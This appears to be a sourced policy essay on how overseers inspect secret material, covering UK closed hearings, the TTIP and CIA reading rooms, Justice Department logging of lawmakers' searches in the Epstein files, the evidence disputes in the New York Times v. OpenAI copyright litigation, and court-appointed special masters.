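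The advocates have complained about this system for years. In a joint response to the government's proposals in 2011, they objected to the ban on communication, to receiving evidence late and to having no practical way to call evidence. In 2021, 33 advocates, who between them had worked on every case under the 2013 act, made a joint submission to an official review. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) introduced the submission. The advocates take part in the system they criticise, but few people outside the government and the courts have seen the secret evidence and can judge how well anyone challenged it.

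Parliament had required the review to follow the act's first five years, which ended in June 2018, but Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, did not start it until February 2021. He finished that December, and the government published his *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) a year later. In its official response in May 2024, just before a general election, the UK Government said that closed hearings properly balance open justice with national security, and that Ouseley's report had made this very clear. Angus McCullough, a leading special advocate, found the response underwhelming and pointed out in *Washed-up* (2024) that it had arrived nearly six years after the review was due to begin. Parliament still had no official review of how closed hearings had worked since 2018.

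### When the person with the answer cannot be asked

A lawyer who has read the whole file may still miss an innocent explanation that the affected person could give in a sentence. For example, the FBI wiretapped Carter Page, an adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, with the surveillance court's approval. Chin notes that the case renewed concern about the court's one-sided hearings. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had failed to tell the court about Page's past relationship with another US intelligence agency. That agency had approved him as a contact for several years, and he had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers.

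Page could have explained this himself. An amicus reading the application would have had no particular reason to ask, and could not have asked him without revealing the wiretap. Since 2024, Congress has required officials applying to the court to certify that an application is accurate and complete, and to include potentially exculpatory information they know about. The requirement helps only if the officials recognize such information and are honest about it.

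In 2009, the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, reduced the problem for terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements without a criminal trial. It ruled that the government had to tell suspects enough about the allegations to let them give their special advocates useful instructions, even if the evidence stayed secret. Someone who knows the government suspects him of attending a meeting in Leeds in May can offer an alibi without learning who reported it.

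The limits on communication exist because a question can reveal a secret. If an advocate asks a client whether he visited a certain apartment on a certain evening, the client learns that someone was watching and may work out who. Even an honest lawyer might not realize which detail identifies the source. Disclosure can also put witnesses in physical danger. For this reason, the judge in an American prosecution over support for a charity that helped fund terrorism let two Israeli security officers testify under false names. The defense still received more than 20 volumes of material that one of the officers had used to form his expert opinion.

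Closed hearings can also be better for a claimant than the US approach to civil cases. CIPA covers only criminal prosecutions. In a civil case, the US government can invoke the state-secrets privilege, and if the court agrees, neither side can use the secret material, even if the lawsuit cannot continue without it. In 2011 the Supreme Court left a $2.55 billion dispute over a Navy stealth aircraft unresolved because deciding it would have exposed secrets. A British court could have considered such evidence in private, though one side would have had to trust a special advocate to challenge it.

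The British ban on questions could probably be narrower without creating much danger. An advocate who asks permission to put a question to the client reveals the defense's line of argument to the government. American lawyers worked around a similar problem in the prosecution of Admiral John Poindexter over the Iran-Contra affair. Prosecutors had handed over hundreds of thousands of pages without clearly marking which parts were classified. The two sides agreed that Poindexter's lawyers would pick the documents they wanted to use and that security officers from several agencies would check them without telling prosecutors which ones they had checked. A similar separate team could review an advocate's proposed questions for clues to a source and advise the judge, who would make the final decision. The government's trial lawyers would never see the questions.

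## Who controls a secure review room, and can reviewers do their work there?

Overseers, like source-code experts in patent cases, often have to read secrets in a room provided by the party that owns the secrets. That party controls the opening hours, the equipment and who may enter, and it may be able to see what each visitor reads. Legislators in Washington and Berlin have worked under such conditions, and some got much more done than others.

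### The rules inside

The European Parliament's room for the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a trade deal that the European Union and the United States negotiated but never concluded, had fairly typical rules. Under the Parliament's *Specific modalities for the consultation of TTIP non-consolidated and consolidated documents* (2015), a member first had to sign for a security briefing, then email to book a slot of up to two hours. At the door, an official of the Parliament's Classified Information Unit wrote down the time. The member signed a declaration accepting the secrecy rules, which prohibited copying or removing documents, and put all electronic devices in a locker.

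The official stayed in the room throughout the visit. Members could take handwritten notes, but only on watermarked paper that the unit supplied, and they could keep the notes afterward. Before a member left, the official checked that the documents were complete and recorded the time again.

These rules were already looser than the earlier ones. GUE/NGL, a left-wing group in the Parliament, complained in the room's first year that only selected members could enter and that note-taking had been banned until September.

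### Two hours in Berlin

Members of national parliaments got access later. In December 2015 the EU's trade commissioner announced reading rooms in all 28 capitals, according to IISD's *European Commission gives in to pressures for increased transparency of TTIP texts*. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *TTIP reading rooms in EU Member States* (2016) explains that each government chose which ministry would house its room, under common rules that the European Commission had negotiated with the United States.

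Germany's room opened in the economy ministry on February 1, 2016. Correctiv's *35 square meters of transparency* (2016) reports that up to eight members of the Bundestag could read at once, in two daily sessions of two hours each, on computers with no internet connection and with a guard present. They could take notes but not copy quotations, and they could not discuss the contents publicly or quote them in parliamentary debate.

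In *Read this German MP's account of the TTIP reading room*, Kipping wrote that she faced about 300 pages, which left 24 seconds a page. The text was in English, and a dictionary was available. She could not bring a specialist, even one with a security clearance. To show why that mattered, she gave an example from a leaked report, in which American negotiators assured Europeans that they could still make "science-based" regulations. She argued that this sounds harmless unless the reader knows that the United States considers much of Europe's food safety law unscientific. A trade lawyer could have quickly explained this.

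Kipping, a left-wing opponent of the deal, reported that nothing she read changed her mind, which is weak evidence about the text. Her complaint about time and expertise is much stronger, because a supporter would also have had only two hours and no lawyer.

Under the agreement that Correctiv obtained, the United States could respond to an unauthorized disclosure by withdrawing its consent to any or all of the national reading rooms, so a leak in Lisbon could have shut out members in Berlin.

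### The Senate's study on the CIA's computers

In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the CIA's detention and interrogation of suspected terrorists. In a speech to the Senate, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, the committee's chair, Feinstein (2014), said the committee had wanted the documents delivered to its own offices, as in earlier inquiries. CIA director Leon Panetta instead proposed a secure building in northern Virginia. The committee agreed on the condition that the CIA provide a separate computer network with a drive for the committee's own work, and that technicians be the only CIA staff with access to it.

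The CIA owned the equipment, ran the network and monitored all activity on it, including the committee's side. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015) acknowledges that the agency never built the walled-off network the two sides had discussed. The agency relied on access permissions instead, and its technicians could see everything.

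The material eventually reached 6.2 million pages. Before releasing each page, the CIA had outside contractors read it several times, partly to catch anything the president might want to withhold. This review, meant to limit what fully cleared Senate staff could see, gave the contractors access to secrets they would not otherwise have seen. The documents arrived without an index, so the staff asked for a search tool.

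Feinstein said the CIA removed about 870 documents or pages in February 2010 and about 50 more in May. The agency's accountability board put the total at 926 and dated the removal to May. The board said someone had mixed these files in with the released ones before anyone had checked them for privilege. When Senate staff asked about the removal, CIA personnel first denied it, then blamed the contractors, then said the White House had ordered it. The White House denied giving the order. The CIA apologized and put most of the documents back, and the White House counsel promised that it would not happen again.

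That year the staff also found drafts of an internal CIA summary called the Panetta review. Feinstein said the drafts acknowledged serious wrongdoing, some of which the agency disputed in its official response to the committee. The CIA regarded the drafts as privileged and outside the scope of the inquiry. Staff said they had found them with the search tool the CIA supplied, and the board later confirmed that flaws in the tool had exposed protected files until April 2013. The staff took a redacted printout of part of the review to a safe in the Senate. When Feinstein formally requested the whole document in late 2013, CIA officials began to suspect that the committee already had some of it.

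The CIA searched the drive of the committee's majority staff without asking Feinstein. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) says that a CIA lawyer had three technicians use their administrator rights to look through the drive three times between January 9 and 12, 2014. John Brennan, the CIA's director, ordered a halt on January 14. The agency's Office of Security nevertheless did its own review, in which it searched all of the majority staff's emails on the network by keyword and read some of them. In February the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. Feinstein told the Senate that the acting general counsel had been chief lawyer for the unit that ran the detention program, and that the committee's study mentioned him by name more than 1,600 times.

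The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014), published on July 31, concluded that five employees (two lawyers and three technicians) had improperly opened the committee's drive or caused others to open it. It found no factual support for the accusation against the Senate staff, and said the technicians had not been candid in interviews. Brennan apologized to the committee's two leaders, according to PBS. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation into either side.

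The accountability board, which Brennan convened, disagreed with much of this and recommended no discipline. It pointed out that nobody had signed a final agreement, that staff clicked past a warning about monitoring whenever they logged in, and that the staff had sometimes asked the CIA to search their side for missing files. It found that agency personnel had improperly seen five staff emails, none of them substantive.

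The board's account helps explain why the lawyers thought they were allowed to search, but it is less convincing as a defense of the search. In June 2009 the committee's leaders had asked in writing that only technicians have access and that they share nothing with colleagues. Panetta replied that other CIA staff would need to load, organize and redact documents. Neither letter suggested that the agency could search the committee's drive to find out what the committee knew.

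The committee still completed its work, after five and a half years. In December 2014, Feinstein announced a 500-page public summary, backed by a 6,700-page classified report (*Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention*, 2014). The committee's staff had a search tool, a place to keep their drafts and years to read, none of which Kipping had in Berlin.

### Searching the Epstein files

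In November 2025 Congress ordered the Justice Department to publish its records on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in 2019. The department released more than 3 million pages, many with passages blacked out. On February 9, 2026, it began letting members of Congress search less-redacted versions at one of its offices.

CBS News' *Bondi had list of a Democratic lawmaker's Epstein files "search history"* quotes a representative who described four computers "in a really tiny room." Each member had a personal login, could not bring a phone, and could take notes only by hand. The department did not let members bring staff. In a letter to Attorney General Pam Bondi, House Oversight Democrats (2026) estimated that members would need more than seven years to check 3 million pages, even if they used all four computers whenever the room was open. That allows a little over a minute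 a page, assuming an eight-hour day and a five-day week.

Photographs from a House Judiciary Committee hearing on February 11 show Bondi holding a page headed "Jayapal Pramila Search History" that listed at least eight files. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat who questioned Bondi that day, had read the files the previous morning and confirmed that the list was accurate. In its invitation, the department had told members that it would log the dates and times of their visits, but not that it would record their searches.

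A spokesperson said the department logged every search "to protect against the release of victim information." That concern was real, since by one lawyer's account the department's public release had already exposed the names of nearly 100 women, and the files in the room contained more. If a name leaked from the room, a log could show who had opened the file. But that concern does not explain why the attorney general took a list of what a critic had read to a hearing, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Speaker Johnson says he disapproves of Justice Department logging lawmaker searches* noted that the department offered no explanation.

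Some Republicans objected too. House Speaker Mike Johnson said, "I don't think it's appropriate for anybody to be tracking that," but added that he was sure it was an oversight. Representative Nancy Mace told NPR that one or two department employees watched members at the computers, TIME reported.

In their letter of February 13, Jayapal and two senior Democrats demanded that the department stop the tracking, provide computers in the Capitol complex and give selected committee staff access. They also asked whose searches the department had recorded, how it had used the records and how long it would keep them. The department repeated its earlier statement in response, according to Axios' *Dems tell DOJ to "immediately cease" Epstein files "spying"*. On March 19 House Judiciary Democrats (2026) wrote again to say that the department had not agreed to a new process. They alleged that it was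 recording even members' handwritten notes, which members had to write on paper it supplied.

Bondi lost her job in April, partly because of how she had handled the files. The same month, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General announced its *Audit of the Department of Justice’s Compliance*, whose stated aim is to examine how the department identified, redacted and released records. The announcement does not mention the search logs, although Representative Jamie Raskin had asked the inspector general to investigate them. The department does not appear to have announced any change to the room or to its logging.

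Within two days, visiting members of both parties had found passages that they said the department had wrongly blacked out, according to ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026). The department later removed some redactions. In November the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticized the department's redactions in a 137-page report. One of its examples, according to the Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026), was the name of an Emirati businessman, which members had learned by reading an unredacted email. A member who already suspected a particular page could check it in minutes, but nobody could review the whole collection.

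| | CIA building, from 2009 | Berlin, 2016 | Justice Department, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | CIA | German economy ministry | Justice Department |
| Material | 6.2 million pages | About 300 pages | More than 3 million pages |
| Readers | Cleared committee staff and senators | Members of parliament, without aides | Members of Congress, without aides |
| Notes and copies | Drafts on a network drive; printouts, with CIA review before removal | Handwritten notes, no quotations | Handwritten notes |

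The Senate committee had the most intrusive host, yet produced by far the most work. Trained staff with enough time seem to matter more to a large review than who hosts it. The choice of host mainly affects whether documents stay where reviewers left them and whether the people under investigation can follow the inquiry.

### Two uses of an access log

An access log records what each person opened, searched or requested, and when. An agency can use it to trace a leak, but also to learn what an overseer is looking for. House Oversight Democrats raised this danger by quoting a federal appeals court, which said that what Congress is looking at can "provide clues as to what Congress is doing." Bondi had Jayapal's list about a day after Jayapal did the reading, soon enough to prepare answers.

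A rule could let leak investigators search the log for everyone who opened a particular document, but prohibit searches for everything a particular person opened, which is what someone preparing for a hostile hearing would want. Suppose a victim's name appears online, and it comes from a file that four members had opened. The keeper of the log would give investigators those four names and the dates, but nothing about what else the four had read.

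This rule would miss a spy who copies thousands of files before any of them surfaces. Software could alert the keeper to bulk copying without reporting what each person searched for. At the CIA building, monitoring detected conduct in late 2009 that led to one Senate aide's removal from the team, and in May 2010 it caught an aide trying to get around a block on printing. Meeting the members' March 2026 demand for no monitoring "under any circumstances" would have removed this protection, which is hard to justify when the files contain the names of abuse victims.

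Officials can trace some leaks without recording what people read. Kipping noticed that the TTIP texts were full of errors such as "andd" and "teh," and wondered whether officials had planted them to identify the source of a leaked copy. She had no proof, and careless typing would also explain the errors. Giving each reader a slightly different text would let officials trace a verbatim leak, but not a paraphrased one.

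A log of overseers' prompts to a restricted AI model would reveal more than Jayapal's list, because a prompt usually contains the full question, while a file number gives only a rough idea of what the reader wanted to know.

### Moving the room into the legislature

The European Parliament ran its own review room. Its staff kept the visitors' register, and incidents were reported to Parliament's security authority, so trade negotiators did not need to know who had visited or how often. Germany's economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, said he would have preferred to put the German room in the Bundestag.

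Reviewers can face unreasonable rules even in their own building. The Independent's *TTIP controversy* quotes a journalist's description of a locked, soundproof room in the basement of the US Capitol, where senators could read the draft of a Pacific trade deal. They could not bring assistants or phones, or take notes. Members in Brussels could take notes, but only because the institutions that supplied the documents had agreed.

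Who controls the computers matters more than where the room is. If the Justice Department had put the four terminals in the Capitol but connected them to its own server, it could have logged every search just as easily. Feinstein argued that the CIA could not have removed documents if the review had taken place in the Senate, but that is true only if the Senate had kept its own copies on its own machines.

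An agency can reasonably hesitate to hand over copies on that scale. The CIA's network held the true names of officers and sources and the locations of secret prisons, which the agency had a legal duty to protect. But the Senate committee already had secure offices, and the CIA had delivered classified documents to the Senate before. The committee had also agreed to let the CIA remove the most sensitive names and locations before documents left the building. That seems a better compromise than keeping six million pages and all of the committee's drafts on a CIA network.

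### Sealing the log

If the owner has to host the files, someone else could keep the log. In Congress, the House Sergeant at Arms or the Office of Senate Security could hold the log encrypted and open it only after a written request identifying the leaked item. The agency would still know who had entered the building but would not see their searches.

It matters a great deal who decides that a breach has probably occurred. The CIA's lawyers thought they were investigating one in January 2014. Their technicians began by looking for documents with certain names, but within days other employees were reading staff emails. If the lawyers had needed to submit a request to an outside keeper, they would at least have had to explain their suspicion before anyone searched.

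An office that answers to the House might be slow to expose a member who leaked. Both parties would need a say in its decisions, as they would with an office that cleared congressional staff. A judge or an inspector general could decide when the parties disagree. Inspectors general are limited, though, because they work inside the agency. The CIA's inspector general found against his colleagues, but the board that Brennan convened then rejected many of his conclusions.

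Brennan proposed a joint investigation with the Senate, but his staff had already searched the committee's drive, and Feinstein objected to any further CIA inquiry on constitutional grounds. She might have accepted a joint investigation if the two sides had agreed on that procedure in 2009.

### Putting the terms in writing

The CIA's accountability board similarly recommended that any future network shared with another branch of government have a signed document covering who owns the network, who monitors it and how to report an incident, with regular reviews as problems arise. It also advised the agency against putting the same officer in charge of both running and overseeing a network.

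A good agreement would also specify who may read the log, for what purpose, and how long anyone may keep it. It would prohibit using the log to prepare for hearings and require the owner to give notice before withdrawing a document. It would specify what reviewers may report publicly and let them bring cleared specialists.

Written terms can also favor the owner. The Commission and the United States wrote the detailed TTIP rules, and every reader had to sign them. Kipping objected to being told that access showed "an exceptional degree of trust." Only the readers, not the governments that set the rules, faced penalties.

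An owner that breaks the agreement should face a consequence too. The simplest would be having to deliver copies of the documents to the legislature if it opens the reviewers' files or misuses the log. A committee is most likely to get such a clause before it enters the room. In 2009 the Senate committee was threatening to subpoena the CIA, which offered access partly to avoid a long court fight. By the time the CIA removed the first documents in 2010, the committee's staff had already done months of work on the agency's computers.

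## What happened when litigants inspected OpenAI's data and models?

The closest test so far of these controls on AI is a group of copyright lawsuits. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had copied millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other publishers brought similar cases, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles all the cases together. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang has decided many of the disputes over evidence. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) put the number of works in dispute at 10.8 million. OpenAI says the copying was fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent.

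To argue their case, the publishers wanted evidence from OpenAI's computers showing which of their articles were in the training data and how often ChatGPT repeated them to users.

### One room in San Francisco

Much of the public detail comes from a July 2026 motion by five groups of publishers, who file together as News Plaintiffs (2026) and want the court to punish OpenAI. They quote hearings and letters at length, but they chose which passages to include.

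The Times reportedly asked in February 2024 for documents on how OpenAI had used its articles in training. OpenAI offered to let the Times inspect the training data under rules to be negotiated, and the two sides talked for months. At a hearing that September, OpenAI's lawyer said the company had no tools to search the data efficiently and that a search would take either side a very long time.

OpenAI proposed a "sandbox," a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts would search the data on laptops that OpenAI supplied. The court described it as "a very, very tightly controlled environment." The law firms for the Times and the Daily News had no offices in the city. The court asked why it would be more efficient for the publishers to do the searching, but it ordered the sandbox and told the two sides to work out how to equip it.

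The publishers complained to the court on November 2, 2024. They alleged nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week alone, and said OpenAI had refused to install some software they had provided in advance and had shut down searches already in progress. On November 20 they said OpenAI's engineers had erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines (simulated computers hosted on larger ones) used for the searches.

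OpenAI denies that it destroyed evidence. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company says that the Times asked for a change to one machine's setup, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. OpenAI says no actual data was lost and the Times only had to rerun its searches.

The two accounts are compatible on the main point, that OpenAI made a change and the publishers' results were no longer usable. The training data itself survived, which is presumably what OpenAI means by "no actual data," but each visit to inspect it required a flight across the country and an expert's time. Blame depends on whether anyone had told the publishers that the drive was temporary, which neither account establishes. Unlike the CIA's removal of documents from the Senate's review, this loss could happen without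 anyone wanting to hide anything, because OpenAI's engineers could alter the machine where the inspectors kept their work.

After the erasure, the publishers argued again that OpenAI should search its own data. They spent another three months negotiating which searches it would run, and OpenAI produced the results about nine months after the September hearing. This was roughly what the publishers had wanted before the sandbox existed.

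### Paying by the query

Litigants have to query a model, not just inspect its training data, to find out what it outputs. The Times and OpenAI also disagreed about how much querying OpenAI should provide. OpenAI reportedly proposed about $15,000 of credits, while the Times estimated that it would need $800,000.

A query budget is a form of access control because it limits what an inspector can find. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so detecting a rare behavior may take a great many attempts. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one per 833,000 conversations.

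Suppose that a query costs 10 cents and that an inspector's queries produce copied text at the same rate. A budget of $15,000 buys 150,000 queries, which have about a 16 percent chance of producing at least one copy. A budget of $800,000 buys 8 million queries, which would produce nine or ten copies on average.

A publisher's expert would probably do much better than this, for instance by giving the model the opening of an article and asking it to continue. But an inspector who finds nothing on a small budget still can't tell whether the behavior is absent or just rare. Counting the budget in the developer's credits also favors the developer, because it sets the price of a query and only it knows what a query costs to run.

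A litigant's queries to a model can become evidence. The Times attached to its complaint an exhibit of ChatGPT answers that copied its articles, and OpenAI accused the newspaper of manipulating prompts to force them. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI asked Wang to order the Times to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit. OpenAI also wanted to question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit.

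OpenAI has a reasonable point. Fifty copied answers are much stronger evidence if they came from 100 attempts than if they came from two million, and only the full record of prompts can show which. But a developer that can read the prompts while testing is still under way learns what the inspector suspects, much as the Justice Department learned which Epstein files Representative Jayapal had opened. A fairer rule would let inspectors test in private, then require them to disclose every attempt, including the failures, if they decide to rely on the results.

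### An expert from another AI company

In April 2025 the New York court allowed an expert employed by another AI company to see confidential files, because OpenAI had not shown that the two companies were real competitors.

The ruling softens the usual exclusion of competitors' employees. The objecting party has to show that the expert's employer is a rival, not just that it is in the same industry. That helps an inspector who wants someone from a small firm selling a different kind of AI product, but not one who wants an engineer from Google or Anthropic. Both companies compete with OpenAI, and their staff probably know the most about models like OpenAI's.

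### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted logs of what ChatGPT had written to its users. OpenAI could hardly claim that these conversations were staged, but the users had nothing to do with the lawsuit and many had discussed private matters.

Evidence was also disappearing, because OpenAI keeps conversations in a searchable form for about 30 days before deleting or compressing them. In January 2025 the publishers told the court that OpenAI might be deleting relevant logs. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, the court refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats of users who wanted theirs deleted. On May 13, after the publishers tried again, the court ordered OpenAI to start preserving all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

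That order covered conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI opposed it in public and in court, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it set a bad precedent. In October the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty under the order, with some exceptions, in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

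Meanwhile, the publishers asked OpenAI for a sample of 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected, partly because of the engineering work required, and offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and proposed to provide only the relevant conversations. On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing details that would identify users.

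OpenAI fought the order for two months. In a brief to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale violated the rule that discovery must be proportionate to the needs of the case. News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern "simply a pretext." According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), Wang thought the company had not shown how users were at risk once it had de-identified the logs and the protective order applied. Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. He noted that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible.

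De-identification leaves some risk, because someone who describes an unusual illness and a small town may be recognizable without a name. But the protective order limited who could see the logs, and OpenAI says it provided them under controls that restrict copying and printing. The judges in effect relied on both de-identification and restricted access, which seems sensible when neither would be adequate alone.

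Both sides also argued about Concord, another copyright case, in which Anthropic had offered to produce 5 million prompt-output pairs without filtering them for relevance. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to Wang that the judge in Concord had never needed to decide whether a company must produce logs wholesale. The case is a useful comparison for logs, but those pairs were also records of past use, so it does not show how a court would supervise an opponent sending new queries to a model.

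On December 15, 2025, OpenAI produced the 20 million conversations after using an AI tool to black out private details. The tool made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. At a hearing a month later, the court called the result "unusable." OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, near the end of the period for gathering evidence. The publishers say it still hides some of their own names and web domains, which are the terms they would search for.

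In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text.

### The tools OpenAI said it lacked

The publishers filed their motion for sanctions on July 9, 2026. They mainly allege that OpenAI misled them and the court for two years about what it could search. They base the allegation on testimony from Vincent Monaco, an employee OpenAI had chosen to speak for it, and on documents from Project Giraffe, an internal effort to limit regurgitation (a model's repetition of text from its training data).

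| OpenAI's statement | What the publishers allege |
|---|---|
| September 2024: it had no tools to search the training data efficiently | It had already built tools to search that data for the publishers' articles |
| May 2025: it had no mechanism for searching a large set of output logs for specific content | It had already searched ChatGPT logs for their content |
| August 2025: 20 million records was "far larger than any dataset I have previously scrubbed using this API" | By June 2023 it had 78 million conversations, which it had already de-identified |

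The last two statements come from sworn declarations by Monaco. The publishers also allege that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched the logs of its paid API for the examples in the newspaper's exhibit. They say that after the lawsuit began, OpenAI made tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations unsearchable by compressing them, and that it kept deleting logs after the May 2025 preservation order. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the Times's lead lawyer, Ian Crosby, as saying that OpenAI "lied to the Times, the Daily News plaintiffs, the public and the court."

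These are one side's claims, and outsiders cannot fully check them because most of Monaco's testimony is redacted in the public copy of the motion. Readers can see the publishers' description of what he admitted, but rarely his own words.

OpenAI answered the sanctions motion in mid-August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that it accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case." OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. It also argued that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were complaining about routine practices in a hard-fought case, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

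Some of OpenAI's earlier statements suggest a more specific defense. In early 2025 it told the publishers that the Giraffe tool they had identified did not do what they asked for. In February 2026 it told the court that it could not search *all* its outputs for *any* training data, and that Giraffe addressed "a different question," though a closely related one. A company might well be able to search 78 million prepared conversations and still be unable to search tens of billions of compressed ones. Monaco's August statement could also be literally true if somebody else had scrubbed the larger dataset or had used another tool. But the publishers wanted to know whether OpenAI could search any useful quantity of logs for their articles, and a narrowly accurate answer would have left them with the wrong impression.

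The court has criticized OpenAI's conduct on a related matter, finding that Monaco was poorly prepared for his first deposition (questioning under oath before trial) in January 2026 and that a pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the examination. According to a news report reproduced by Currier, a copyright blogger, Wang ordered Monaco to answer questions for another 3.5 hours and put off deciding on sanctions until she saw how he did. The testimony behind the July motion came from that second session. In February, Wang also referred to "an ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with her preservation order.

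In October 2026 the court granted a motion by OpenAI that accused lawyers on the publishers' side of failing to disclose that they had funded a key study, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to October 30, 2026, lists no ruling on the sanctions motion, though OpenAI would have more reason to list a victory than a defeat. Rijo reported that as of November 2, the court had not decided the main question of fair use either.

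### What is the sample worth?

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose. They also ask it to find that the full logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying, to tell the jury so, and to make OpenAI pay their costs. Under Rule 37, a court can take a disputed fact as proven if a party disobeys an order to produce evidence. A court may presume lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if it finds the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

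OpenAI is now using the disputed sample in its defense. The publishers say OpenAI had deleted more than a million of the conversations they selected and replaced them with others, and that it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. That comes to at least 1.7 million conversations, or nearly 9 percent of the sample.

The missing conversations probably matter less for verbatim copying than the publishers suggest. Even if they had contained copied articles ten times as often as the rest, the total would have risen only from 24 to about 43. People who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall may be more likely than most to delete their conversations, but that tendency would have to be very strong to change this conclusion.

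The substitutions could matter more for retrieval, in which ChatGPT fetches an article from the web to answer a question. The publishers say that the final sample underrepresents such conversations and that the 88 million older logs contain none. A count of verbatim copies would also miss close paraphrases, which may leave readers little reason to visit the newspaper's website.

Even at a rate as low as one in 833,000, 10 billion conversations would include about 12,000 verbatim copies. It would be fair for OpenAI to call that rare and for the publishers to call it a lot of copying, which is why both sides fought so hard over who would choose and prepare the sample.

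### When only the owner knows what it has built

Even if the court finds that OpenAI never lied, the publishers had to rely on the company's description of its own systems when they negotiated. The court ordered the sandbox after hearing that a search would be as slow for OpenAI as for anyone else. OpenAI also cited its own cost estimates in arguing for a sample one-sixth the size the publishers wanted. Nobody outside the company could test these claims at the time.

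OpenAI submitted five sworn statements from Monaco, but they did not solve the problem. The publishers made progress by other means. In June 2024, OpenAI emailed them a list of search terms that included the word "Giraffe", and by February 2025 they had found related datasets named in a project document and a source code directory. They then needed a judge willing to make a witness return and answer properly. By their count, the effort took at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences.

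The motion also shows that physical access can be of little use without an explanation of the data. For months OpenAI opposed producing the 78 million conversations. In May 2026, after the court had ordered it to produce them, it told the publishers that the dataset had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers had been able to open the files for a year without understanding what they were. The publishers suggest that OpenAI either hid the data there or did not know it was there.

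An overseer could avoid some of this by first asking the developer, "What tests of this kind have you run, on what data and with what tools?" That question is much harder to answer narrowly than "Can you search all of your logs?" A company that can search 78 million conversations may truthfully answer no to the second question. The developer should have to answer in writing and under oath before anyone agrees on a method of inspection. Its answer should include tools it built for other purposes and a plain description of each dataset.

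This would not cover everything. A company can claim legal privilege over tests its lawyers ordered, and the court refused, at least for the time being, to make OpenAI produce or list the Giraffe evaluations it ran after the lawsuits began. But an overseer who knows a test exists can argue for access to it, and can refuse to accept a slow and expensive inspection as the only option.

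## What can a special master or other neutral expert add?

In the OpenAI litigation, OpenAI and the publishers gave the court conflicting accounts of what OpenAI could search, and the publishers could not check OpenAI's account. A court or legislature faced with such a dispute can send in someone who works for neither side. Judges have a formal procedure for this, and parliaments have improvised their own.

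### When a judge may appoint a master

*Rule 53. Masters*, in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lets a federal court give a special master any duty that the parties accept. Without their consent, a master can still handle matters before or after trial that no available judge could handle effectively and in time. At trial, a master can recommend findings only on issues that no jury will decide, and only in exceptional conditions or to work out complicated accounts or damages.

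Judges must still decide some questions themselves. In 1997 a trial judge appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, to propose findings on whether Microsoft had broken an earlier antitrust settlement. An appeals court ended the appointment the next year because that question was central to the case.

The judge must hear the parties before appointing a master, but the Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals' *Benchbook* (2023) reads the rule as allowing an appointment over their objections. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Masters—United States* lists what the appointment order must state, including the master's duties and limits, when the master may talk privately with one side or the judge, and how the court will review the findings. One or more parties pay the master, or the money comes from a fund at stake in the case. The benchbook warns that sovereign immunity, which shields governments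 from many claims for money, may prevent a court from making an agency pay. A developer that sued the Commerce Department over access to its model might therefore have to pay the whole bill.

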